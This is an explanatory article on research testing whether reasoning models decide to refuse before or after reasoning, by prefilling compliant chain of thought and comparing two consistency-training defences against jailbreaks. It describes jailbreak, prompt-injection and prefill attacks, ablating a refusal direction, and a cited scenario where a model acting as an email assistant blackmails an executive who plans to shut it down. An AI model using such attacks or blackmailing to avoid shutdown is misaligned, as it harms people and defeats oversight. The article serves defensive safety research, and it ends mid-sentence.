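# Testing whether a reasoning model refuses before or after it reasons, by prefilling compliant chain of thought

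## Reasoning models, refusals and prefilling

Compliant chain-of-thought prefilling tests whether a reasoning model refuses a harmful request before or after it reasons. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before it answers. (Tokens are the words, word fragments and special markers that a language model reads and writes.) The experimenter replaces the model's reasoning with text that concludes in favour of answering, then lets the model write only its answer. If the model complies, the inserted reasoning was enough to make it comply. If it refuses, the refusal must have come from the request itself or from computation that took place before the reasoning began. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) introduced the test to compare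 two kinds of safety training.

### One exchange, token by token

A chat model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it, in a fixed pattern called the chat template. OpenAI (2025) documents the template for its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, using an example in which the user asks what 2 + 2 is.

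The string begins with a start marker, the word "user", a marker that introduces the content, the question, and an end marker. A second start marker and the word "assistant" follow. The model then writes a channel marker, the word "analysis", another content marker, its reasoning (a remark that this is simple arithmetic), and an end marker. Next it writes a new assistant header with the channel "final", followed by the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." The software stops at the return marker that follows.

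The thinking block is the reasoning and the markers around it. The response is the text after that block, addressed to the user. Other developers use different markers. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. The assistant-turn boundary is the short run of template tokens between the user's text and the first word of reasoning. Shah and colleagues count six of these tokens in GPT-OSS-20B, from the end marker of the user's message through the content marker that opens the reasoning.

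These six tokens are the same whatever the user asks, but what the model computes at them differs from request to request. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state, and revises that list layer by layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's update as

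$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the internal state of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The attention term draws on the states of all tokens from the first up to $i$, and the MLP term works on token $i$ alone. So the states at the boundary can already carry a good deal of information about the request. After the last layer the model converts the state into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the string, and the cycle repeats.

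Given a request $x$ with its template tokens, the model first draws its reasoning $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$ and then its response $a$ from $p(a \mid x, r)$. The model computes each word of the response from the request as well as the reasoning, so the response can go against the reasoning.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals tend to be formulaic. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The same training can make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

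A jailbreak disguises a harmful request as, for example, a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or a supposed change of instructions, so that a model that would have refused the plain request answers the disguised one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls this a failure of invariance, because the model's behaviour changes with the wording even though the intent stays the same. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines jailbreaks formally. An attacker applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to a prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse, producing the jailbreak $P_j = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the response fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge compares the response with the original request because the disguise may hide what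 the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a response judged harmful.

### Models without reasoning

A chat model with no thinking block starts its response immediately after the boundary, with words like "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) concludes that such a model has to decide at the boundary whether to refuse. In principle it could begin to comply and then stop, but two papers from June 2024 suggest that the models of that period seldom did.

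Arditi and colleagues looked inside 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the internal states at the template tokens after the instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a vector $\mathbf{r}$, a direction in the space of internal states. They then intervened in two ways. Erasing the direction from every state,

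$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one, sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ made the models refuse harmless requests: Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Changing internal states in this way while a model runs is called steering. It gives causal evidence, since the experimenter alters the state and sees whether the behaviour follows.

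Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

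Qi and colleagues studied models' outputs and found that safety training acted mainly on the first few tokens. They compared the token probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base model, which had no safety training, assigned to harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly at the start and little afterwards. They also tested the effect of prefilling the models' answers. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When they prefilled safety-trained models with the start of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens.

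They attribute this shallowness to how developers trained the models. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half a harmful answer, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever gets partway into a harmful answer during reinforcement learning, so nothing teaches it to recover. Different training can reduce the shallowness. Qi and colleagues got more robust models by adding examples that start harmfully and turn back to a refusal, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one at positions 20 to 100 of the response.

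### Where a reasoning model could decide

A thinking block adds room for the decision to move. Yamaguchi and colleagues distinguish three places where it could fall:

- on entering the reasoning, at the assistant-turn boundary, in which case the chain of thought elaborates a decision that already stands;
- within the reasoning, at some sentence where the model concludes that it should or should not help;
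- on leaving the reasoning, as the model closes the thinking block and begins the response.

There is some evidence that the decision to refuse comes early. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. They applied it to the state at the first token of the thinking block to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Across four open-weight models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted assistant-header tokens partway through a model's output and found that probes could detect a safety signal far more clearly at those tokens than in the generated text around them.

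However, a probe shows only that information is present at some point, and the model may not use it there. Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled the reasoning many times for each request and found that the outcome also depends on which chain of thought the model happens to write. Both findings can be true if the model already leans strongly toward refusing or complying at the boundary, but its reasoning sometimes reverses that.

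Where a model decides to refuse matters most to people building defences. Deliberative alignment, the method behind GPT-OSS-20B's safety training, teaches a model to recall a written safety policy in its chain of thought and reason about whether the request breaks it. If the refusal depends on that reasoning reaching the right conclusion, an attacker who alters the reasoning can remove the refusal. Shah and colleagues cite attacks that do this by hijacking a model's safety reasoning or by drawing it into prolonged reasoning that weakens the refusal. They also cite models that, without being attacked, recognise a request as harmful in their first steps and then persuade themselves to comply. A refusal already fixed at the boundary should be less vulnerable to both problems, so Shah and colleagues compared activation consistency training (ACT), which acts on internal states at the boundary,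 with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which acts on the written reasoning and response.

Whether a model decides to refuse before or after it reasons also matters for oversight. Developers hope to catch unsafe intentions by reading chains of thought, but a chain of thought that follows an earlier decision is a poorer guide to how the model reached that decision.

### Prefilling and its two meanings

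Prefilling means placing text in a model's output so that the model continues as if it had written that text. This works because the model's internal states depend only on its parameters and the tokens in its context, and there is no separate record of which tokens it generated and which someone else inserted. The only sign of an insertion is the text itself, which may be something the model would rarely have produced.

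Developers have long used prefilling for harmless purposes. Anthropic's documentation for earlier Claude models recommended it for skipping preambles and enforcing formats such as JSON. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a use closer to the test, in which developers insert an empty thinking block so that the model responds without reasoning first. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the empty block as "prefilled in the assistant turn".

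The test puts a full chain of thought where Qwen3's developers put an empty one. It needs two versions of one model, the undefended model from before the safety training under test and the defended model from after it. The undefended model produces a compliant trace $r'$, a chain of thought that decides to answer the harmful request. The defended model then samples its response from $p_{\text{defended}}(a \mid x, r')$. Only the thinking block in the string is changed.

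Engineers also use "prefill" to mean the phase in which a model processes its whole input in parallel and produces the first output token (*Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*, 2026). The model then generates the rest one token at a time in the "decode" phase. Papers on refusal use both senses of "prefill". When Ri and colleagues report that the refusal signal "spikes" at the end of prefill, they mean the end of the input, with nothing inserted into the output. An inserted chain of thought also passes through the engineers' prefill phase, because the software gives it to the model together with the request.

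The test requires control over the thinking block, so open-weight models are in practice the option for outside researchers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* presents access to the raw reasoning as useful for analysis and safety research. Hosted models can block the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says both models return an error when a user tries to prefill the assistant's message, and its *Preserved thinking* adds that users receive thinking blocks only in encrypted form, each tied to the conversation that produced it. Outsiders therefore cannot run the test on these models, though Anthropic presumably could.

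## The first experiment: two safety trainings given the same compliant reasoning

In May 2026 Shah and colleagues ran the test on five open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it. They trained each model against jailbreaks twice, once with BCT and once with ACT, and prefilled both versions with the undefended model's compliant reasoning. The ACT versions refused almost every time, while most of the BCT versions complied. Interpreting this difference requires knowing what each training does to a model and how well the two versions resisted jailbreaks when they generated their own reasoning.

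### Two kinds of consistency training

BCT and ACT are forms of consistency training, which takes a model's behaviour on one prompt as the target for its behaviour on another. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request, $p_{\text{clean}}$, with a disguised version of it, $p_{\text{wrapped}}$. If the model refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one, training only has to extend the refusal to the disguised one, and nobody has to write example refusals. But a model that answers the plain request would learn to answer the disguised one as well.

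James Chua and colleagues devised BCT in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. BCT trains a model on text. With a reasoning model it has three steps:

1. The undefended model receives the plain request and writes its reasoning $r$ and its response $a$, normally a refusal.
2. The trainer swaps the plain request for the disguised one and keeps $r$ and $a$ as they are.
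3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make $r$ and $a$ more probable after the disguised request.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative log-probability of the whole text, which splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log p_\theta(a \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}, r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The first term trains the model to reason about the disguised request as it reasoned about the plain one. The second term trains it to refuse after that reasoning. Shah and colleagues allowed the undefended model up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning when it wrote these targets, and a refusal is usually short, so most of the text that BCT trains on is probably reasoning.

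ACT trains internal states instead. It comes from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The undefended model first processes the plain request, and the trainer stores its internal states at the assistant-turn boundary. The model in training then processes the disguised request, and the loss measures how far its states at the same tokens are from the stored ones:

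$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(p_{\text{clean}},\,p_{\text{wrapped}})} \sum_{\ell \in L} \sum_{t \in T} \left\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell, t] - \mathrm{sg}\!\left(h_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell, t]\right) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $h[\ell, t]$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $L$ is the set of all layers, and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ denotes the undefended model's parameters. The stop-gradient function, sg, treats the stored states as constants, so training can only move the states for the disguised request towards those for the plain one.

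The loss compares a set of tokens, $T$. Shah and colleagues put both requests through the chat template and took the longest ending that the two strings shared. A jailbreak rewrite generally doesn't end with the same words as the original request, so $T$ contains only about six template tokens. The model writes nothing during ACT training, so the length of its reasoning doesn't affect the compute required.

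Six tokens can be enough to change a model's behaviour because every token the model writes afterwards can draw on the states at those six. If those states match the ones that follow a plain harmful request, the model should continue as it would after such a request. It can also draw on the states of the disguised request itself, which ACT does not constrain.

Irpan and colleagues tested the underlying idea before training any models. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google, on questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer, and overwrote its internal states with those from the same question without the hint. When they did this at every layer and every prompt token, the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised this only to 65%, which is why the ACT loss covers all layers. Training on all prompt tokens made the models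 behave erratically, so the loss covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

Either loss, minimised alone, could damage the model's behaviour on ordinary requests. Shah and colleagues therefore added a second term to both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}.$$

The benign term is the same loss computed on harmless instructions, with the same instruction used as both members of the pair. Under ACT, it penalises any drift in the boundary states for harmless requests. Under BCT, it trains the model to keep writing what the undefended model wrote. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in all ACT runs against jailbreaks.

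### What was known from models without reasoning

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that they ran with thinking turned off. The methods performed about equally on sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B, for example, resisted the user's wrong suggestion in 67.8% of cases before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT.

BCT was much stronger against jailbreaks. Averaged over two test sets, the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 5.7% after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. ACT caused less over-refusal, with the model answering 88.3% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 75.5% after BCT. Shah and colleagues describe these earlier results as roughly comparable, with BCT slightly ahead. That is fair for sycophancy but understates BCT's lead on jailbreaks. The size of that lead makes the reversal they found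 on reasoning models more surprising.

The two methods also change a model differently. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the internal states for the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Neil Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured the average shift in internal states that each method caused in the same model. BCT's shift was unrelated to ACT's in the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of the network, and pointed partly the opposite way in deeper layers.

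BCT and ACT both work by shifting the model's internal states, but in different directions. Gautam and colleagues found that blocking the shift at any one of the middle layers removed nearly all of its effect on the answers with both methods, so BCT does not affect only the last step, where the model picks its words. They tested this with sycophancy questions put to a chat model, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals in reasoning models.

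### Training on a hundred jailbreaks

Shah and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used half for training and half for testing. They paired each training request with a jailbreak that the undefended model had answered. Some jailbreaks came from existing datasets made with PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps revising a prompt until another complies, and a Qwen model wrote the rest. This gave about 100 pairs for each model, and they added 100 harmless instructions. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and learns a small set of new ones.

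ACT and BCT used the same pairs, but two features of the set-up may have favoured ACT. The first is that Shah and colleagues adjusted the size and placement of ACT's additional parameters for each model, while they used largely the same recipe for BCT throughout because they considered it more stable.

The other is the amount of data. Irpan and colleagues had between 830 and 1,330 jailbreak examples per model, roughly ten times the 100 pairs used here. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to significantly reduce sycophancy in the models it tested, one of which was GPT-OSS-20B. BCT may need fewer for jailbreaks, and it worked well against them on some models even with so few. Still, some of the BCT models in this comparison may have had too little training, and a larger dataset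 might have narrowed the gap.

### Jailbreaks without inserted reasoning

Before inserting any reasoning, Shah and colleagues measured how well each model withstood ordinary jailbreaks. The static test used 98 held-out requests, each with one ready-made disguise. StrongReject, a classifier that rates how fully a response carries out a harmful request, scored the responses from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a successful attack.

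The adaptive test was harder. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write jailbreaks against one particular target, with a fresh attacker for every version of every model. Each attacker practised on 15 requests. It then made 40 attempts at each request, in eight sessions of five rounds, and could see its earlier failures. A request counted as broken if at least one of the 40 attempts succeeded. The table gives both attack success rates in per cent.

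| Model | Static, undefended | Static, ACT | Static, BCT | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, ACT | Adaptive, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15.3 |

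Results on static jailbreaks are mixed. ACT has a clear advantage on the two Qwen models, but on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning, a few attacks succeeded after ACT and none did after BCT. The differences on those last two models are within the margin of error for 98 requests, but they don't match Shah and colleagues' claim that ACT's remaining attack success rate is uniformly lower.

ACT did better than BCT against the adaptive attacker on four models and tied with it on GPT-OSS-20B. Against Phi-4-reasoning trained with BCT, the attacker succeeded on 15.3% of requests overall, but the rate was 67% on the 15 requests it had practised on and 6% on the other 85. Neither training made Gemma-4-E4B-it safe.

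Qwen3-1.7B trained with BCT failed on 51% of static jailbreaks, with one attempt each, but on only 36% of requests under the adaptive attack, with 40 attempts each. This is odd, because an attacker trained against the model should do at least as well as a fixed set of prompts. The attacker apparently settled on weaker disguises than the ready-made ones, so the adaptive rates should not be taken as an upper limit on how often an attacker could succeed.

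Shah and colleagues also trained separate versions of the models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the user asks the model to process, such as an email. The pattern was similar. On Qwen3-8B, both methods cut the success rate of static injections to below 5% on all three test sets, but an adaptive attacker with eight tries per example succeeded on 94.4% of examples against BCT and 59.3% against ACT. BCT did better on Phi-4-reasoning, but the model's accuracy on one set of ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%. The experiment with inserted reasoning used only jailbreaks.

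### The cost in accuracy

ACT's robustness also came with a drawback. Shah and colleagues tested the jailbreak-trained models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Undefended | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.1 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
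| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 69.6 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

ACT lost between 2.7 and 7.9 points, and BCT between 0.4 and 2.4. Some of this loss may come from longer reasoning rather than lost knowledge, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model had not closed its thinking block within the token limit.

MMLU was the only measure of usefulness for these model versions, and it does not test over-refusal because hardly any of its questions look like harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues had found that ACT caused less over-refusal than the other method, but they used models without reasoning and more training data.

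### Why the inserted reasoning should separate the two methods

The BCT loss suggests a way to defeat BCT. Its second term trains the model to refuse after reasoning $r$ that the model wrote in response to a plain harmful request, and such reasoning nearly always recognises the harm. The training data contain no examples of compliant reasoning followed by a refusal. Whether the model refuses after a compliant trace $r'$ therefore depends on how far the training generalises. Shah and colleagues hypothesised that BCT "learns to pair robust responses with robust reasoning trajectories", and that a BCT model might comply if someone replaced its reasoning.

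ACT acts on the boundary tokens, which come before the reasoning, so nothing inserted into the thinking block can change their states. If ACT has stored a decision in those states, it will still be there when the model begins its response, whatever the reasoning concludes. Shah and colleagues write that the refusal "may be encoded upstream of the chain-of-thought".

The prediction about BCT assumes that a BCT model's response follows its written reasoning. Imran and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it always does. They trained GPT-OSS-20B and a Llama model with BCT to ignore hints that pointed to a wrong answer. On questions where a hint still changed the answer, the trained models mentioned the hint less often than the untrained ones. In those cases the models had learned to write reasoning that looked unbiased, but their answers were still biased. A similar gap between reasoning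 and response could in principle help a BCT model refuse after compliant reasoning, so the outcome was not certain in advance.

### The procedure and the result

For each of the five models, Shah and colleagues collected held-out jailbreaks that the undefended model had answered, along with the compliant trace that led to each answer. They then gave each jailbreak to the ACT and BCT versions with its trace already in the thinking block. The prefill was closed, meaning that the thinking block had ended and the defended model wrote only the response. Both versions saw the same text, so any difference between their responses had to come from their training or, where the software sampled at random, from chance.

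The ACT version of every model refused at least 98% of the time. The BCT versions often followed the inserted reasoning and complied, and most of them lost their robustness.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with Qwen3-8B and a request for help making an illegal drug, disguised as a teacher's lesson on the drug's dangers. The inserted trace contains a note that the subject is sensitive and a plan to present the answer as an educational overview. The ACT version refused in its first sentence, declined however the request was framed, and offered to point the user to legitimate resources. The BCT version adopted the educational framing and began to answer.

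ACT also held up on Qwen3-8B in two stronger variants, an open prefill and a response prefill.

### How much of the contrast is due to the inserted reasoning

The BCT versions were already vulnerable to jailbreaks with their own reasoning, and the test magnified this weakness by using only jailbreaks that the undefended model answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, 63.2% of the static jailbreaks worked on the undefended model and 51.0% worked on the BCT version. If the jailbreaks that worked on the BCT version also worked on the undefended model, as seems likely, the BCT version would fail on about four in five of the selected requests even without the inserted trace. A high rate of compliance after the trace is therefore weak evidence, on this model, that the trace caused it.

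The same calculation gives 29% for Qwen3-8B, 19% for Gemma-4-E4B-it, and zero for GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning. For the last two, any compliance with static jailbreaks after the insertion would be a real change in behaviour. These rates are the baselines for judging each BCT model, though a count on the selected requests themselves would be better.

ACT on Gemma-4-E4B-it failed on 11.2% of static jailbreaks, which by the same calculation could be up to 15% of those the undefended model answers. With compliant reasoning inserted, it refused at least 98% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures mean the model refused more often when its reasoning argued for complying than when it reasoned for itself. The difference may come from how refusals were measured. The researchers used the StrongReject classifier for the static test but what they call a heuristic refusal rate for the inserted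 reasoning, and a response can count as a refusal under one method but not the other. The inserted trace may also make refusal more likely, in which case the 98% doesn't measure how often the model was going to refuse from the start.

The sets of requests may also have differed. The response prefill on Qwen3-8B used 82 requests, but StrongReject scored only about 61 of the 98 static jailbreaks as successful against the undefended model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figure is about 12. Unless the researchers used additional jailbreaks or a looser standard for compliance, the result for that model rests on very few cases. Even if the model refused all 12, its true refusal rate could be as low as 76% at the 95% confidence level.

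These doubts mostly concern the size of the contrast. Chance can't plausibly explain it on Qwen3-8B, where ACT refused all 82 requests even in the response-prefill variant.

### Whether BCT must fail

Gautam and colleagues show that the result depends on the training examples and is not a general weakness of training on outputs. They used BCT to train two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT, to turn back to a refusal when a harmful request was followed by the opening words of a compliant response. After that training, the prefills no longer produced any additional compliance. The inserted text was part of a response and not a chain of thought, but a BCT model should similarly be able to learn to refuse after compliant reasoning if its training data include such cases, which Shah and colleagues' data did not.

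With ACT, the model could not learn anything from the same examples. As Gautam and colleagues explain in a blog post, the inserted words come after all the prompt tokens, so the states at those tokens are identical with and without the insertion. The ACT loss compares only those states, so it is close to zero from the start.

The two studies trained ACT on different pairs, so it could be the best defence against inserted text in one and useless in the other without contradiction. Shah and colleagues trained it on plain and disguised requests, whose boundary states do differ, and the resistance to inserted reasoning was a by-product. In the other study, both members of each pair contained the same request and differed only in the inserted text.

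Training on jailbreaks with BCT can also reduce the effect of prefills, though less strongly. After Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B-IT with BCT on jailbreaks alone, prefills raised its compliance by 34 percentage points, down from 52. Oddly, the success rate of the jailbreaks did not fall, so it is hard to know what the model had learned.

### What the authors concluded

Shah and colleagues write that the experiment suggests ACT's defence is "not merely a learned pattern over safe reasoning traces". They say ACT "appears to encode refusal before chain-of-thought generation", which would make it more robust against attacks that manipulate or replace the reasoning.

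The first of these statements follows closely from the result, because the ACT models refused even though they had no safe reasoning to rely on. The second goes further by locating the decision at a point where the experimenters did not intervene. A model could also produce the same refusals by assessing the request afresh when it begins its response, which would be a recomputed decision. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for ACT's refusal in the boundary states by steering the models along the direction in which ACT had moved those states.

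## Choosing the requests and the compliant reasoning

Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose a set of harmful requests and compliant reasoning for each one. Both choices affect how often a defended model refuses, regardless of the effects of its safety training.

### Which requests qualify

The requests should be new to the defended model, because a model can learn to refuse one particular request without learning to refuse others. The undefended model must also answer them, since otherwise there is no compliant trace to insert. The test uses jailbreaks because the undefended models already have some safety training and refuse most plainly stated harmful requests.

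Shah and colleagues tested on new requests, but PAIR apparently supplied many of the disguises for both training and testing. The results therefore show that refusals carry over to new requests in a familiar kind of disguise.

Keeping only the requests that the undefended model answers biases the sample toward mild or well-disguised harm, because those are the harmful requests that a model with some safety training answers. The defended model started as the same network, so these requests are harder for it to refuse than harmful requests in general. But some may be so mild that answering them would do no damage, and refusing those is over-refusal. Someone should read the selected requests before counting every refusal as a success.

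The sample also differs from model to model. Going by the static test, the undefended Gemma-4-E4B-it answered about 72 of the 98 jailbreaks, the two Qwen models about 61 each, Phi-4-reasoning about 29 and GPT-OSS-20B about 12. Gemma is therefore tested on most of the collection and GPT-OSS-20B only on the few jailbreaks it didn't already refuse, so a 98% refusal rate on each set is not comparable across models. A fair comparison would use only the requests that all five undefended models answered, and there are at most about 12 of those.

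### What counts as an answer

These counts depend on what the experimenter accepts as an answer. StrongReject requires a substantially harmful response. Shah and colleagues used a looser rule in their steering experiments, accepting any response that doesn't open with a stock refusal. By that rule, the undefended Qwen3-8B refused only about 1% of the held-out jailbreaks, so nearly all 98 would qualify.

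The response prefill on Qwen3-8B used 82 requests, more than StrongReject scored as successes, and the looser rule may be part of the reason. Shah and colleagues do not explain the number, but it also appears in their steering results for the same model, where the percentages and confidence intervals fit 98 prompts at the weaker settings and 82 at the strongest, for both harmless prompts and jailbreaks. They would have no reason to select harmless prompts by whether a model had answered harmful ones, so 82 may be the size of a different test set. If so, some of the traces may have led to evasive or harmless answers. A trace that contains a plan for a harmless overview of a dangerous subject is not compliant, and a refusal after it is weak evidence of whether the model can resist a compliant trace.

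It would be safer to check the trace as well as the response. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of inserted text about everyday preferences. They asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which of two options each passage leaned towards, and dropped the passage if Haiku could not tell or got it wrong. For reasoning that argued against the model's usual preference, the check removed one passage in 652 for Claude Opus 4.5 but 17% for Gemma 3 27B, so it is worth doing with small open-weight models. In a refusal test, the judge would read only the trace and predict whether the model was about to comply.

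### More requests from a cautious model

A stronger attack would supply more requests for a model like GPT-OSS-20B. Shah and colleagues' adaptive attacker got the undefended version to comply with nearly all the requests it tried. But a jailbreak that worked once in 40 attempts may have succeeded by chance, so the experimenter should rerun it before relying on it.

Drawing more traces for each request takes less work. In the static test, every model except Phi-4-reasoning always picked the most probable next token, so each produced only one trace per request. A refusal can depend on which chain of thought the model happens to write, so a request it refuses on the first try may produce a compliant trace within the next fifty. These traces would be less typical of the model than the ones it writes by default, but the model would still have written them itself.

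### Where the trace can come from

The undefended parent model, which Shah and colleagues used, is the natural source of compliant reasoning. It differs only slightly from the defended model, so the two should reason in similar vocabulary and at similar length. The parent also wrote each trace for the same request that the defended model receives. However, it supplies no compliant traces for requests it refuses.

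A weaker model with little safety training can fill those gaps, and inserting the same traces into every model under test makes the models easier to compare. But the style of these traces will be foreign to all of them. The traces may also contain mistakes that a more capable model would correct before answering, causing it to depart from the trace for reasons unrelated to safety.

A model trained only to be helpful complies with nearly everything, and if it is made from the same parent as the tested model, it may keep most of the parent's style. But it has little reason to consider harm, so its reasoning may go straight to planning the answer. If the tested model refuses after such a trace, that may be the first time harm has come up. A refusal is stronger evidence when the trace raises the harm and dismisses it, because the model has to go against a stated conclusion.

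Hand-written text gives the most control. The experimenter can fix its length and wording, leave out anything dangerous, and use nearly the same text with every request. But it is also the text the model is least likely to have produced.

### Inserted and resampled text

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether a model would have written the inserted text itself. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point and off-policy if not. They compared the two kinds in scenarios where a model acting as an email assistant learns that a company executive plans to shut it down, and can blackmail him or expose his secrets.

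They took reasoning that had led to such behaviour and inserted single sentences that might deter it, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical consideration. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model continue its reasoning from the chosen point many times and picked continuations that expressed the intended idea.

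The off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail or exposure very little. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the reasoning continued unaffected after about a quarter of the off-policy insertions and 11% of the resampled ones. Taking sentences from the same model did not help. They had no immediate effect in 27.6% of cases, compared with 24.5% for hand-written ones. So whether a sentence fits the reasoning before it seems to matter more than which model wrote it.

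Macar and colleagues' findings suggest that ACT models may refuse simply because off-policy text is easy to ignore. An ACT model presumably almost never writes compliant reasoning about these requests, so the inserted trace is off-policy for it. There are two reasons to doubt that this explains much. The BCT models received the same traces and often complied, although their training had also taught them to write quite different reasoning. A full trace also has less surrounding reasoning to contradict it than a single sentence inserted into reasoning that points the other way.

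Another experiment by Macar and colleagues comes closer to moving a full trace. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, and collected 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the chain cut off after each sentence in turn, and sampled 100 completions for each cut. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they inserted more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. Reasoning that a model wrote for a slightly different prompt can evidently sway its answer, which supports using the undefended parent's traces.

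An experimenter can measure how foreign a trace is to a defended model by calculating the average surprise of its tokens,

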